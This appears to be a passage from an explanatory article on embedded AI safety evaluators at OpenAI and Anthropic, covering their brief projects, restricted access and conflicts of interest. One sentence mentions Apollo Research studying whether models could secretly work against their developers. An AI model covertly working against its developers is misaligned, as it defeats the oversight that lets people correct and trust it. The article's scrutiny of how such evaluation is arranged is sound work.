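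OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short (four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment), the evaluators can't read internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat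 from the pledge.

OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so later ones may be broader. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation of an incident would require the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. This access would close much of the information gap between evaluators and developers, but it would not close a gap in skill between evaluators and the systems they study.

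Independence is a separate problem from access. AI companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic named Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. However, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Goldman's advice to look for an expert's interests applies to the evaluator as much as to the AI being evaluated.
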